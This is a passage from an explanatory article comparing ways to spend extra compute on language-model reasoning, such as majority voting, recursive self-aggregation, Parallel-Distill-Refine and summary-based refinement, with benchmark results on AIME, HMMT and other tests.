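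The experiment's only baseline that uses fresh attempts is a vote over three of them, which scored 54.1% with 10,870 tokens. But Zou and colleagues ran every method at temperature 0, which leaves little variety among the attempts, so this result is weak evidence about fresh attempts.

### Combining several drafts

A vote uses only the final answers, and an ordinary refiner reads only one solution. Recursive self-aggregation (RSA) has the model read several solutions and write a better one, which lets it combine correct steps from different attempts. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, describe this procedure:

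1. The model writes N solutions independently.
2. The system draws N random sets of K solutions from this population.
3. For each set, the model reads the problem and the K solutions and writes an improved one. The N new solutions replace the old population.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of steps, T, and returns a random solution from the last population.

The procedure uses no separate reviewer or score. With K = 1, it refines each solution on its own. Larger sets make the model more likely to see a correct solution. If two of 16 solutions are correct, a single draw has a 12.5% chance of being correct, while a set of four has a 45% chance of including at least one correct solution.

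Venkatraman and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, using N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10. They gave two baselines, majority voting and rejection sampling, the same number of generations, N × T = 160. Rejection sampling keeps only the attempts that the model itself judges correct.

| Method | Generations | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | Reasoning Gym games | SuperGPQA |
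|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 53.9 | 41.9 |
| Self-refinement | 10 | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 65.5 | 43.5 |
| Rejection sampling | 160 | 48.2 | 32.8 | 50.9 | 56.4 | 46.2 |
| Majority vote | 160 | 68.3 | 35.0 | – | 65.2 | 48.2 |
| RSA | 160 | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 69.0 | 47.4 |

*Accuracy in percent, from Venkatraman and colleagues. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and SuperGPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions.*

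RSA beat the vote on every benchmark except SuperGPQA, where the gap was eight questions out of 1,000. Its lead on HMMT is the most convincing, averaging almost four problems out of 30 over four runs. Both methods used the same number of generations, but most of RSA's prompts also included four earlier solutions, so RSA used nearly five times as many tokens in total. It also ran ten steps in sequence, while all 160 attempts in a vote can run at once.

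Fresh attempts still limit what RSA can achieve. Venkatraman and colleagues tracked the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions was right. The accuracy of a single solution rose over the steps towards this share, which they treat as an upper bound. RSA therefore seems to work mostly by spreading right answers the model has already found. A larger population raises the bound but takes more steps to reach it. Aggregation also reduces variety, and on LiveCodeBench the bound fell by 6–8%.

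Parallel-Distill-Refine (PDR), a method from Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, passes a short summary from one round to the next rather than full solutions. In each round, the model writes several drafts in parallel, then distils them into a length-limited summary of points of agreement, contradictions and unfinished parts. Some versions instead keep the few drafts that the model rates highest. In the next round, the model receives only the problem and this summary, and in the last round it writes a single solution.

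On AIME 2024, PDR scored 90.6% and sequential refinement of a single solution scored 90.4%, a difference of one answer out of 480. Both methods used Gemini 2.5 Flash and a total of 442,000 tokens. Because PDR writes drafts in parallel, its longest path was 172,000 tokens, while sequential refinement had to generate all 442,000 in a row over 17 rounds. Across the other settings, sequential refinement gave the best accuracy for a given total number of tokens, and PDR gave the best accuracy for a given waiting time. The experiments don't include a majority vote, so they can't show whether either method beats fresh attempts.

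They also tested adding an explicit review to sequential refinement, where the model finds and explains the errors before revising. This raised o3-mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 73.1% to 77.9%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made almost no difference on AIME 2025 (78.8% and 79.2%) and lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by a percentage point.

### Refining from summaries and better drafts

*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses summaries with a single line of reasoning. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, summarises its work in a paragraph or two, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Keeping each call short saves compute, because the compute needed for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the earlier ones, grows with the square of the text's length. Sixteen short stretches therefore need roughly a sixteenth of the attention compute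 of one stretch with the same total length.

With Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 12 turns, this method scored 56.7% on the November 2025 HMMT. Refining the full previous solution scored 50.0%, and checking it before correcting it scored 46.7%. The summary may help by removing misleading details from a wrong draft. Wu and colleagues then trained the model to reason from summaries, which raised its score to 66.3%.

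Wu and colleagues also compared the method with voting on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems with short answers. A chain of 256,000 tokens was clearly more accurate than a vote over 16 attempts of 16,000 tokens each, both before and after training. This is one of the few comparisons at equal token limits, but the chain takes about 16 times as long to finish.

Wu and colleagues also put the trained model into a generate–verify–refine agent modelled on DeepSeekMath-V2. The agent writes eight solutions, reviews each four times, and refines the highest-scoring ones for up to six rounds.

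| Model | Agent | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.5 | 66.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 64.8 |
| Trained to use summaries | 65.8 | 70.2 |
| Trained, and reasoning through summaries | 74.6 | 75.4 |

*Accuracy in percent on the November 2025 HMMT, from Wu and colleagues.*

In the agent's last row of the table, only the starting drafts changed. The model wrote each draft over eight turns instead of one, and accuracy rose by 8.8 points. Spending more compute on the first solutions can therefore improve accuracy even when a loop will revise them. But the better drafts took up to eight times as many tokens, and Wu and colleagues don't report a simple vote over the eight drafts, so the table doesn't show how much the reviews and refinements added beyond such a vote.

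### Where each approach wins

Voting helps most when the right answer is already the most common one. If a wrong answer is more common, extra votes only make it more likely to win. On AIME 2025, a vote over 160 generations raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy by 24 points, while self-refinement raised it by nine. On HMMT 2025, where the model's initial accuracy was much lower, voting added eight points and self-refinement added 12 with a sixteenth of the generations.

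The form of the answer also matters. Voting suits multiple-choice questions because they have few possible answers. Two correct programs are rarely identical, so Venkatraman and colleagues couldn't use a simple vote on LiveCodeBench. Voting doesn't work for proofs either, but fresh attempts still account for much of the success there, as three of Nemotron's four full-mark proofs at IMO 2026 came from its first round.

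Refinement helps less on problems that models already solve reliably. AGPV made most of its gains on the hardest problems and slightly lowered accuracy on the 30 that all four models had solved at the start. Some models also refine badly. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell over repeated rounds of refinement but rose with voting. Wu and colleagues expect their method to struggle with problems that require a long search, because a short summary can't list everything the model has tried.

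Another test used Omni-MATH problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had not solved once in 256 fresh attempts. With summaries and 256,000 tokens per run, the untrained model solved 20% of them at least once in 16 runs, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. Sixteen runs of that length have about the same total token limit as 256 attempts of 16,000 tokens, so the budgets are roughly equal.

The comparison is still biased against fresh attempts, because the set contains only problems that earlier fresh attempts failed to solve. A problem that the model solves once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts, and a second batch of 256 would then solve it 40% of the time. Running that second batch would show how much of the 20% came from refinement and how much from trying again.
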